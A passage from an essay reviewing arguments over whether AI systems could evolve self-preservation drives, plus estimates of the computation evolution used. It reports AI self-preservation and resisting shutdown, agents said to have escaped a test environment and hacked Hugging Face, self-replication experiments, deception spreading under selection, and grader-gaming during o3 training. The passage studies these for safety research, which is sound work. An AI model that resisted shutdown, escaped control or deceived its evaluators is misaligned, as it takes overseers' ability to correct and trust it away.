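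Hendrycks then imagines two AIs, one easy to deactivate and the other built into a company's daily operations. The company is much more likely to deactivate the first, which leaves the second to shape later systems. Rules could weaken in a similar way. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than an AI told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better. After months without a mistake, companies will also be tempted to remove human checks, because checking is slow and their competitors may have stopped. Hendrycks expects all this to happen far faster than biological evolution, since a new generation of AIs might eventually take minutes to produce.

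However, Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, to cover any behaviour that spreads an AI's information to the detriment of others, whether or not the AI intends it. An AI that takes over a task and leaves people without jobs counts as selfish, even if it does not know what a human is. A chatbot also counts if it is so charming that its users protest proposals to delete it. The argument could therefore be correct without any AI wanting to survive. The company in the example keeps the second AI because removing it would be expensive, which does not require the AI to do or want anything.

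Hendrycks also accepts that selfishness in this sense does not always include self-preservation. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder helps its relatives spread the genes they share. An AI design might likewise spread fastest if each copy were cheap and easy to replace.

### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine* largely in response to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but regard them as a bare minimum. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has proposed a set of scales for judging how Darwinian an evolving population is. Most computer viruses, for example, are a marginal case, because they multiply at different rates but do not mutate. Boudry and Friederich use this approach to compare AI development with the evolution of typical animals.

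| Scale | Typical animals | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Where new variants come from | Random mutation and recombination | Partly trial and error, partly deliberate design |
| Whom a new individual inherits from | Its parents | Many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| Size of each change | Usually small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| What decides who reproduces | Blind selection | People with aims and some foresight |

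They consider the last of these the most important. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws a conclusion justified only for blind selection. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are still thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. They add that a domesticated AI may still be dangerous. An army could select AIs for how well they kill, as breeders have selected some dogs for fighting.

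Hendrycks anticipated the objection and argues in an appendix to his paper that the people who choose between AIs often have little choice. If a company adopts the most competitive AI because it would otherwise go out of business, competition has selected that AI.

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition does not always reward danger. Airlines compete for passengers who want safe flights, and flying has become much safer. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of costly settlements over the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which had revealed serious failures in its security. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and even its developers do not fully understand how it works. Hendrycks's argument is also helped by the fact that a plane crash is obvious to everyone, while the owners of an AI that has become difficult to remove may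 think it is simply very useful.

The two sides agree about the case where AIs start to copy themselves without supervision and the copies vary. Boudry and Friederich would say that these AIs had "gone feral", like farm animals that escape and breed in the wild. They would expect many generations of competition to produce AIs that try to preserve themselves and aggressively resist being switched off.

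### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that developers may be approaching this case. They wrote about evolvable AI, meaning AI whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can evolve. In the abstract, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. In ecosystem scenarios, they write, cheating, parasitism and deception reliably appear even in very simple systems. The parasites in Tierra are an example.

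The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of their examples, shows how hard it can be to tell the two scenarios apart. This system improves programs that write code. It picks a program from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, tests the new version and may add it to the archive for further rewriting. Müller and colleagues think that such techniques are moving closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that people chose the tests, which consist of fixing software bugs and solving coding problems. Since success on these tests largely determines which programs have descendants, this is still breeding, even though nobody plans how the programs change.

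Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeding will keep AI under control. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their reasoning, farmers selected plants and animals for traits that didn't affect who controlled their reproduction. A cow that gives more milk, for example, is no better at escaping. But developers will probably select AIs for cognitive ability, and superior cognitive ability is what lets people control cows.

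Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control, which shows that greater ability need not bring a desire to escape. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so its skill would not help it escape even if it wanted to. The example is therefore weak evidence about an AI that can write software and use the internet.

They also disagree about AI models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues think the many people who copy and change such models form something more like an ecology than a farm. Boudry compares these people to the thousands of farmers who shaped medieval crops without any central plan. He argues that because their aims differ so much, AIs are less likely to converge on a single selfish type. He also argues that if a criminal selects AIs for their ability to get past security filters, the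 harmful purpose is the criminal's. That is a reasonable point about motives, but it doesn't make those AIs any less dangerous to the victims.

In July, PNAS published a short version of Boudry's criticism and an answer, *Reply to Boudry*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They maintain that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complicated AIs by their outward behaviour. Such testing can easily miss rare failures. If an AI does something catastrophic once in 100,000 tasks on average, a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it.

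They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which AI systems broke into computers and installed copies there. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that such abilities make an ecosystem scenario possible. Because the worst outcome would be the collapse of human society, they want regulators to act before the danger is certain.

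Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS published eight days later, list what a regulator would have to check for:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances on its own;
- whether changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later copies;
- whether it has ways of producing new variants, such as rewriting or retraining itself;
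- whether something, such as market success or evading detection, makes some variants spread more than others;
- whether it can reach outside resources, such as rented computers.

An AI that breaks into a computer and installs an exact copy of itself has reproduced and passed on its traits. But a stronger tendency to survive cannot evolve until the copies have heritable differences that affect how well they spread.

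In *What Does AI Want?*, his answer to that reply, Boudry warns that precaution can also do harm, as when several countries suspended a COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots although the disease itself caused far more of them. He also thinks that people confuse two meanings of "goal". An animal's goals are drives that persist in every context and are tied to self-preservation, while a program's are narrow targets that apply only in certain contexts. A language model that produces a false statement may be imitating deceptive people, but Boudry does not count this as real deception, because whether the model is copied in the future does not depend on whether anyone believes the statement.

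Commenters objected that AI agents already pursue goals over increasingly long periods. One described an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The commenter called this functional self-preservation, but by their own account the agents were protecting their pursuit of a task, which would make survival at most an instrumental goal.

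Even so, Boudry supports banning the release of self-replicating AI agents, and thinks some will probably get loose eventually. He agrees with Müller and colleagues that attempts to remove them could make the survivors hardier, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies are at large and one in a thousand is resistant to a removal tool. The tool deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies and half of the resistant ones, leaving 999 ordinary copies and 500 resistant ones. Almost all the copies are gone, but the resistant share has risen from 0.1% to 33%.

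People still disagree about how close such a scenario is and how it would end. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AIs helping the defenders. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. A commenter on his earlier essay added that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, so escaped AIs might keep some of the docility developers selected for. How long they would keep it depends on whether docile copies spread as well as the others.

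### Does training reward staying switched on?

These arguments all concern which AI systems people keep or copy, but most of what shapes an AI's behaviour happens earlier, in training. In *The Resource Frame*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2026) argues that nothing in training resembles the struggle to survive. He writes that training selects parameters for performance on tasks, that researchers select designs and training methods for the same reason, and that neither kind of selection targets the persistence of an individual system. An animal that fails to keep itself alive stops passing on its genes, so every ability that animals have evolved had to be compatible with survival. An AI can be stored for a year, run for a minute and stopped again without losing any of its abilities.

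Drexler adds that many AI products combine dozens of models that run only while needed. It is unclear what an AI in such a system would preserve as "itself". Several robots might also share what each learns, so that their knowledge lasts even if no single robot does. Drexler accepts the logic of instrumental convergence but thinks many writers forget that it applies only to an AI that acts on goals of its own. An AI can reason about goals, even about survival, without acting on any of its own.

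The weak point in this argument is that training can reward a tendency without targeting it. Floreano and Mondada's robots evolved to recharge because a longer life brought a higher total score. Gradient descent could produce a similar tendency in a single network that had no rivals and left no copies. For example, an agent might earn one point for each hour it works in a ten-hour training run, but if it passes a certain office, someone switches it off two hours into the run. It earns ten points when it avoids the office and two when it doesn't, so training will strengthen whatever made it stay away.

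The agent might learn only a habit of avoiding one office. If training included many kinds of interruption, the habit could become a general tendency to avoid being stopped, which would be a drive. Designers could remove the incentive by awarding the agent the points it would have earned in the lost hours, so that every run earned ten points. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest for a model that answers one question at a time, since nothing the model does can extend its run. The argument is weaker for agents that work for hours and lose reward if somebody interrupts them.

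Drexler accepts that AIs could come to preserve themselves through reinforcement learning in long-running environments, imitation of human writing and some design choices. He calls the resulting risks contingent, because developers can avoid them by training and building AIs differently. He also argues that people who think every sufficiently capable AI will be dangerous have to prove a universal claim, so he can answer them by showing that some safe designs exist. This is a fair answer, but it does not show that developers will choose the safe designs, which is the question Hendrycks raises about competition.

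The selection Drexler does see favours whatever pleases people. He worries about AIs that, like social media feeds, give users what they seem to want and leave them worse off.

### AIs that design their successors

If AIs design the next generation, breeders still decide which systems have descendants, but not what the descendants are like. Harris has built a mathematical model of this situation. People decide how much computing power to give each design's descendants, and this amount is the design's fitness. The programs determine which successors they propose. The quantity of each design n in the next generation is

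yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

where the sum runs over all designs m in the current generation, yₘ is the quantity of design m, fₘ is its fitness, and Qₙₘ is the probability that m proposes n as its successor. In the standard biological model, mutations can be reversed. Harris's designs form a branching tree instead, and evolution never returns to an earlier point on it.

One might expect fitness to rise over time, but Harris shows that it need not. In the simplest case, each design proposes a single successor that is slightly worse than itself, and fitness falls for ever. A tree with two branches shows that even a very successful design can be a dead end. Here the numbers in brackets are fitness values, and design A proposes B half the time and C half the time:

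A (1) → B (3) → 0.5 → 0.5 → 0.5 …

A (1) → C (1) → 2 → 2 → 2 …

B is three times as fit as C, so B's descendants make up 75% of the next generation. But they are poor designs, and three generations later they make up less than 5% of the population. Harris calls the long-run growth rate of a design's descendants its lineage exponent. It is 0.5 for B and 2 for C, and it determines which branch lasts. The population ends up with an average fitness of 2, although a design with a fitness of 3 once existed.

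Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable value if two conditions hold. There must be an upper limit on fitness, and every design must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever reproduces itself. If each design in the example tree devotes 10% of its offspring to locked copies, and the remaining 90% follow the same pattern as before, the averages become:

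| Generation | Average fitness without locked copies | Average fitness with locked copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 1.93 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.89 |

By the tenth generation, locked copies of B make up about 90% of the population, and the average keeps rising towards 3. This can fail if fitness has no upper limit, because new designs may keep appearing that are so successful that they outnumber all the locked copies, even though most of their own offspring are useless.

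The model also implies that selection can favor deception if people can be fooled. Suppose a design's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real ability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it. Harris assumes that the two parts evolve independently and proves that, under the same two conditions, the population approaches the maximum of both. For example, suppose ability contributes 2 to every design's fitness and deception adds 1 to the fitness of some. If both kinds of design pass on their traits exactly, deceptive designs multiply 1.5 times as fast as honest ones. Starting from 1% of the population, they reach 37% after ten generations and 97% after twenty.

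People control fitness throughout, so this is a breeder scenario, and breeding alone does not prevent deception. *The Selfish Machine* had argued that deception could evolve only if it built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and that nobody had given a compelling reason to expect this. Harris does not give one, because he assumes that deception increases fitness. Boudry thinks that at present it does not, because AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively. In Harris's terms, deception would then reduce fitness and die out. Whether this happens depends on how much deception evaluators catch, and retraining could also favour deception that is harder to catch. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of by human judgement. AIs might still cheat on the tasks, but they would gain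 nothing by misleading people.

Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its AIs do not communicate, combine their code or adapt to what people do. He also sees no use in attributing intentions to them, so "deception" here means only a trait that makes evaluators rate a design above its real usefulness. The same mathematics would apply to Hendrycks's example of an AI that a company finds hard to remove. If being hard to remove added to a design's fitness independently of its ability, the trait would spread whether or not any of the AIs wanted to survive.

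## How much computation would it take to repeat evolution, and would it be enough?

Selection had hundreds of millions of years to give animals their drives, whereas developers usually train an AI in months. Someone who accepts the comparison with evolution might therefore expect drives to appear only with vastly longer training. Researchers compare the two processes by amount of computation rather than by years, because a computer can run through a simulated life in seconds. They measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as the multiplication of two numbers.

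### From worms to 10⁴¹

The best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra, who wrote it for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, wanted to know how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her six reference points was all the computation that animal nervous systems have ever performed. She multiplied three rough figures:

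1. **Time.** Animals split off from other complex life about 600 million years ago, and nearly all of them have neurons. She rounds this to 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. **Number of animals.** Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, are alive at any moment. She takes 10²¹ as the typical population of human ancestors.
3. **Computation per animal.** The best-studied nematode has about 7,500 connections between its neurons. She assumes that simulating such an animal takes about 10,000 FLOP per second.

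The product is 10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Nematodes dominate the sum because there are so many of them. Seven billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, which is close to the nematodes' 10²⁵. But there have been billions of people for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time, so Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was small and simple. Today's nematodes stand in for the populations from which selection picked human ancestors, including the animals that died without offspring.

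Cotra estimates that a single human life takes 10²⁴ FLOP, allowing a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for a person to reach full productivity. Evolution's total is 10¹⁷ times as large. The two figures cover different processes, since a child starts with the reward circuits that selection built and learns what to do with them.

Cotra doubts that evolution is the best reference point and gave it a weight of only 10% in her forecast. She thought there was about a 10% chance that the methods of 2020 would need even more computation than the evolution-based estimate.

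Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had started from insects instead. They allowed for 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, as many as a fruit fly has, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 FLOP with a very simple model and 1.2 million with a realistic model of its electrical activity. The most detailed models would take about 10¹⁰ FLOP, while models that treat many neurons as one unit might need only a few FLOP per neuron.

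Shulman and Bostrom calculated that a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second to run a billion years of this in a single year. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total would be between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. The lower figure looks like a mistake. Even at 1 FLOP per second for each neuron, simulating 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than real time would take 10³⁴ FLOP per second, or 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. With that correction, their lower figure nearly matches Cotra's estimate, although the two calculations include different animals.

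### Does the world have to be simulated too?

Cotra's estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the surroundings that nervous systems respond to. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, compares this to simulating the Go program AlphaGo without a board. He wasn't sure how detailed a world would have to be for intelligent life to evolve in it. For comparison, he noted that the game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, while a realistic planet might need more than today's supercomputers can provide.

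In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt used the yardsticks to calculate totals. Running Minecraft for a billion years would add about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and running a computer model of the atmosphere would add about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Both amounts are negligible compared with 10⁴¹ FLOP.

However, one Minecraft world could not hold 10²¹ worms, and the computation needed per animal matters more. If simulating a worm's surroundings takes as much computation as simulating the worm, the total doubles, and if it takes a thousand times as much, the total rises to about 10⁴⁴. An agent with no body that can run short of anything has no use for hunger, so anyone who saves computation by leaving out bodies and scarcity may also leave out the reasons for drives to evolve.

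Another approach avoids the question of detail by starting from energy. The Earth absorbs and re-emits about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, the Landauer limit:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, the Earth's energy would pay for about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. Ege Erdil, whose calculation Ahuja and Schmidt describe, then made several deductions:

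- two orders of magnitude (factors of ten), because the Earth's surface is about a hundred times warmer than that;
- two or three, because one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures;
- four or five, because real systems work far above the limit;
- two or three, because most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution.

Erdil estimated 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. The smallest and largest deductions would give 10⁴⁶ and 10⁴³. Ahuja and Schmidt thought the theoretical limit was still too generous, so they instead used the rates at which a human brain and a human body turn energy into computation. They got upper bounds of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰, slightly below Cotra's figure.

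An energy budget limits what evolution can have computed, but not what a computer would need to imitate it. Water flows downhill without calculating anything, while a simulation has to work out where it goes. A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose took this thought to its extreme and proposed simulating every molecule:

10¹⁰ people × 10²⁸ atoms each × 10⁶ for other life and the environment × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁶⁰ FLOP

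This estimate assumes 1 FLOP per atom per second, which Ahuja and Schmidt consider far too low. But there is little reason to think that fear depends on the position of every atom in a rabbit. Floreano and Mondada's robot evolved a tendency to recharge with only a crude simulated battery. Shulman and Bostrom likewise doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that copies nature most closely.

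### Was the Earth lucky?

All these figures describe one history that produced intelligent life. People could only find themselves on a planet where intelligent life evolved, so their existence is little evidence of how often evolution succeeds. This is an observer selection effect. Suppose evolution runs on a million planets, using 10⁴¹ FLOP on each, and produces astronomers on only one. The astronomers would calculate that intelligence takes 10⁴¹ FLOP, but anyone repeating the process at random should expect to need 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

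Shulman and Bostrom consider a much worse case, in which only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces intelligence. Its inhabitants would still find that intelligence had evolved on their planet. How much this should worry us depends on unsettled questions about how observers should reason. One view, the self-indication assumption, holds that people should favour theories on which more observers exist, which means theories on which intelligence evolves easily.

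Erdil estimated the correction at no more than six orders of magnitude, using a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which intelligent life requires several "hard steps", each of which would normally take far longer than a planet remains habitable. With n such steps, the chance of completing them all within time T is roughly proportional to Tⁿ. Hanson's middle estimate is one expanding civilisation for every 10²⁰ planets. To make success likely on a single planet, T would have to grow by a factor of about 10^(20/n), which is about 2,000 for six hard steps and 5 million for three. Simulating one world for longer would therefore take far less computation than simulating 10²⁰ separate worlds.

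The correction may also be zero. The model implies that hard steps should be spaced fairly evenly through the Earth's history, about 300 million years apart. If all the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years, as Erdil suggests, they came too quickly to include a hard step.

For drives, the selection effect should be weaker still. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* looks for evidence that the selection effect does not distort, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points to signs of intelligence in octopuses, crows and elephants. Human observers would exist even if octopuses were not intelligent, so human existence does not guarantee octopus intelligence. The same reasoning applies to an octopus that explores a jar. It applies less well to hunger, because octopuses and people may both have inherited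 some control of feeding from a common ancestor.

### A better search, and what it might leave out

Other considerations lower the figure. Evolution did not select specifically for intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom list the ways in which this made it an inefficient means of producing it. Immune systems evolved for ages in competition with parasites. Mutations that had always been lethal kept occurring. Larger brains used more energy and matured more slowly, and in very dangerous places animals died before the benefits of learning could make up for these disadvantages. A programmer could avoid much of this inefficiency and could set a series of tests, each slightly harder than the last. Shulman and Bostrom thought this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and found no good way to narrow the range.

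Gradient descent further reduces the computation needed. In a network with 10,000 parameters, changing each one separately to see which changes help would take 10,000 extra trials. Gradient descent calculates all 10,000 slopes with about as much computation as a few trials, provided that the score depends smoothly on the parameters. When the score is whether an agent lives or dies, training has to estimate the slopes from noisy results, so it saves less computation. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn considers evolutionary search so inefficient that he would reduce the weight of Cotra's evolutionary estimate from 10% to 3%.

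But a way to evolve intelligence with less computation may not produce drives. A programmer who wants reasoning would remove the predators, because they kill promising learners for reasons unrelated to their intelligence. Fear was useful because of those deaths, so someone who wanted to evolve it would have to keep the predators and spend computation on learners that die early. Cutting the computation by 25 orders of magnitude could therefore lead to a clever agent without bringing animal motives any closer.

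Not every drive needs something like 10⁴¹ FLOP. Even if the homing robot's tiny network had needed 1,000 FLOP per step and the robot had taken ten steps a second, ten days of evolution would have used less than 10¹⁰ FLOP. A tendency to recharge is simple, and the physical robot needed no computation to simulate its environment, but the gap of 31 orders of magnitude leaves plenty of room for drives that need far less computation than repeating the history of animals.

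### How far away are today's training runs?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation used in AI, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though its list may lag behind the newest models. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites New York Times figures that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, about fifty million times what the company's first GPT model used in 2018. Cotra's total is about 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) times the figure for GPT-6 Astra.

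The computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated in November. At that rate the gap would close in

log(10¹⁴) / log(5) ≈ 20 years

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing more slowly, by a factor of 2.5 a year. If training runs slowed to the same pace, closing the gap would take 35 years. The table starts from 10²⁷ FLOP and shows that some of the corrections change the answer little, because at a steady growth rate each order of magnitude takes the same time.

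| What has to be matched | FLOP | Years at 5× a year | Years at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt's lower figure | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 19 | 33 |
| Cotra's estimate | 10⁴¹ | 20 | 35 |
| Erdil's estimate from energy | 10⁴⁵ | 26 | 45 |
| Cotra's estimate, with six orders of magnitude for luck | 10⁴⁷ | 29 | 50 |
| Every molecule | 10⁶⁰ | 47 | 83 |

These calculations are not forecasts, because growth at this pace almost certainly can't last for twenty years. Epoch AI reports that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, computation would become about 2,900 times cheaper in twenty years. Spending on a single run would still have to rise about 34 billion times to buy 10¹⁴ times as much computation. If a run costs $100 million today, the larger run would cost about 30,000 times the world economy's current annual output. If spending stayed the same,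 it would take about 81 years for chips to become cheap enough to buy that much computation.

Growth in training computation may slow well before money runs out. About a third of the increase since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects slower growth after 2027 if developers stop lengthening runs and don't add chips to compensate. The largest runs have also been growing faster than the world's stock of AI computing power, and a single run cannot keep taking a larger share of that stock indefinitely. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

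The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. At full speed, the data centre could perform about 3 × 10²¹ operations per second and would need about a trillion years to perform 10⁴¹ operations.

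The comparison slightly understates the computation used for AI, because evolution's total includes its failures, while Epoch AI counts only each model's final training run and not experiments or abandoned versions. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5's final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, although developing GPT-5 probably took more in total. Counting experiments would narrow the gap, but even a hundredfold increase in AI's total would still leave it at twelve orders of magnitude.

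### What cheap abilities imply about drives

Models trained on about 10²⁷ FLOP or less already write working software, explain proofs and plan long tasks. In 2020, Cotra's middle estimates for transformative AI ranged from about 10²⁸ FLOP, based on a human lifetime, to 10⁴¹, based on evolution. Whether or not those estimates are right, developers did not have to repeat evolution to get abilities that no animal other than humans has.

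The early appearance of these abilities in language models does not by itself show that drives will appear early too. The models did not follow a shorter version of the route that animals took. They learned from text written by people whose brains had already evolved. In that sense, a training run begins with some of the results of the 10⁴¹ FLOP, much as a student can learn calculus in a year without repeating the centuries of work behind it. A model can also acquire human motives directly from the same text.

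The small amount of computation required undermines the claim that AI cannot have drives until training matches evolution in scale. But it gives no reason to think that training creates drives, and an agent that already understands its world may need fewer of them.

Agents that learn without human text are a cleaner comparison. Cotra calculates that AlphaStar, a program that learned the strategy game StarCraft, trained on about 10,000 human lifetimes of experience, or roughly 10¹³ seconds of play, using about 10²³ FLOP. Her estimate for evolution implies 10³⁷ seconds of animal life, though much of that was the life of worms. Unlike animals, AlphaStar never had to find food, avoid illness or raise young.

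### How large was the largest simulated ecology?

The simulated agents that learned to fetch food from dry land got even less computation. In Bejjani and colleagues' largest worlds, about 60,000 agents lived at once for 2 million steps. The bigger networks had about 25,000 parameters, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per step, so an agent needed about 50,000 FLOP to choose an action. All the agents' decisions together took

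60,000 × 50,000 × 2,000,000 = 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

An H100 chip ran such a world in about ten hours. The networks use 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes at half its 8-bit speed, so in theory it could have performed about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in that time. The agents' decisions account for 1/6,000 of that total.

Moving data took some of the remaining time. Every agent has its own network, and reading 60,000 of them from the chip's memory takes about a thousandth of a second each time, which adds up to half an hour over the whole run. Much of the rest presumably went on simulating the world, including the water, the growth of energy and the births and deaths. This illustrates Sempere's objection on a small scale, since the surroundings may have taken far more computation than the nervous systems. If the same factor of 6,000 applied to the history of life, Cotra's 10⁴¹ would become 6 × 10⁴⁴.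 The true factor is smaller, because no program keeps a chip working at its rated speed.

Cotra's total is more than 10²⁵ times what these agents' networks used, so it is unsurprising that the populations evolved foraging and little else. The size of this gap also means researchers could test the effect of scale long before they could repeat evolution. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP uses as much computation as about 28 million of these ten-hour runs, even if each run used the chip at its full rated speed. Researchers could use a thousandth of that computation to run one enormous ecology and see whether new tendencies kept appearing.

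### How much can selection learn in a generation?

Computation measures the effort a process takes, while information measures how much the process changes what an animal inherits. In 1961, the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated how fast selection can add information.

Suppose one animal in 1,024 carries a useful variant and selection spreads it to the whole population. The variant's share has to double ten times. Information theory counts each doubling as one bit, the amount needed to answer a yes-or-no question, so the genome has gained ten bits about what works. But a variant's share can only grow if animals without it leave fewer young, and a species can afford only so many of those losses. If selection multiplies the favoured share by eᴸ in each generation, it gains L / ln 2 bits. Kimura took L to be 0.199, which gives

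0.199 / 0.693 ≈ 0.29 bits per generation

On Kimura's figures, with one generation a year, selection would have added about 10⁸ bits of useful information to the genome in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when most of the main animal groups appeared. That is less than 20 megabytes, a small part of the human genome's capacity, which Cotra puts at about 750 megabytes.

The physicist David MacKay found that sex can raise the limit considerably. In his simplified model, a genome has G positions, each good or bad, fitness is the number of good ones, and the fitter half of the young survive. The population gains at most about one bit per generation if offspring copy a single parent, but it can gain on the order of √G bits if two parents' genes mix, because good variants from different families can come together in one animal. For a genome with 10⁸ positions, that would be about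 10,000 bits per generation. Real genes interact, so the gain in nature is probably smaller. Shulman and Bostrom mention MacKay's limits as one way to measure the power of evolutionary search.

If evolution used 10⁴¹ FLOP to accumulate about 10⁸ bits, it used about 10³³ FLOP per bit, a million times as much as one of the largest current training runs uses in total. This ratio is too high, because Kimura's estimate of the bits follows one line of descent, while Cotra's estimate of the computation covers whole populations of animals. Even so, the amount of computation seems to reflect how little information selection adds to the genome in each lifetime much more than how much information was needed.

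### How much can an agent learn from an episode?

An agent in reinforcement learning faces a similar limit when it receives only a pass or a fail. If it passes with probability p, the result supplies on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is one bit when the agent passes half the time, which is the most it can be. An agent that passes 99.9% of its episodes gains only about 0.011 bits from each, because it could nearly always have predicted the result.

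Each bit takes more computation when episodes are long. The table shows what 10²⁷ FLOP would allow if running an agent takes 10¹⁵ FLOP for every second it experiences, as Cotra assumes for a human brain. It ignores the extra computation needed to update the network.

| Length of an episode | Number of episodes | Most information from passing or failing |
|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds | about 30 billion | about 30 billion bits |
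| One year | about 32,000 | about 32,000 bits |

Cotra builds the same effect into her estimates. Her formula multiplies the computation per second by the "effective horizon length" and by the number of horizons that training requires. The effective horizon length is roughly how much experience an agent needs before it can tell whether a change helped. Her middle estimate for transformative AI is about 10³¹ FLOP with short horizons and about 10³⁸ FLOP with horizons of around a year. She suspected that some abilities might need the longer horizons because selection shaped them over whole generations.

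Drives are most useful when the final result comes too late and too rarely for an agent to learn from it. Late and rare results also make training slow to produce drives. Evolution had half a billion years to shape animals one death at a time, but a developer who pays for year-long episodes will want a faster signal. Developers usually add rewards for intermediate progress. For example, a program scored on how many of fifteen tests it passes can receive up to four bits of information at once.

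The limit applies to what an agent learns from the reward, but the agent can learn much more from what it observes. A language model that gave the right next word a probability of one in eight receives three bits from that word. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Reinforcement learning then starts with a network that already contains many possible tendencies.

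Picking one tendency out of 1,024 takes ten bits, so a few thousand informative episodes could be enough to strengthen a motive that a language model had already learned from text. This may have happened with the wish to satisfy a grader during OpenAI's o3 run. An agent that starts with random connections has no learned tendencies to choose from. Training has to build its detectors, its habits and anything that resembles a motive, using only information from the agent's own experience. The two kinds of agent could therefore end up with very different numbers of drives after equally long training.

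### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Selection can keep improving organisms for a very long time, even in a simple, monotonous environment. In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski put the same strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* into twelve flasks with a little glucose. Every day since then, apart from some interruptions, researchers have moved 1% of each population into a fresh flask. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes between six and seven doublings, so a year adds more than 2,000 generations. The experiment has now passed 75,000 generations.

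Lenski's group also froze samples every 500 generations. The researchers can revive an ancestor, let it compete with its descendants in one flask and compare how fast the two grow. Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported in 2013 that after 50,000 generations the descendants grew about 70% faster. The gains came quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Average fitness w after t generations fitted a curve of the form

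w = (1 + bt)ᵃ

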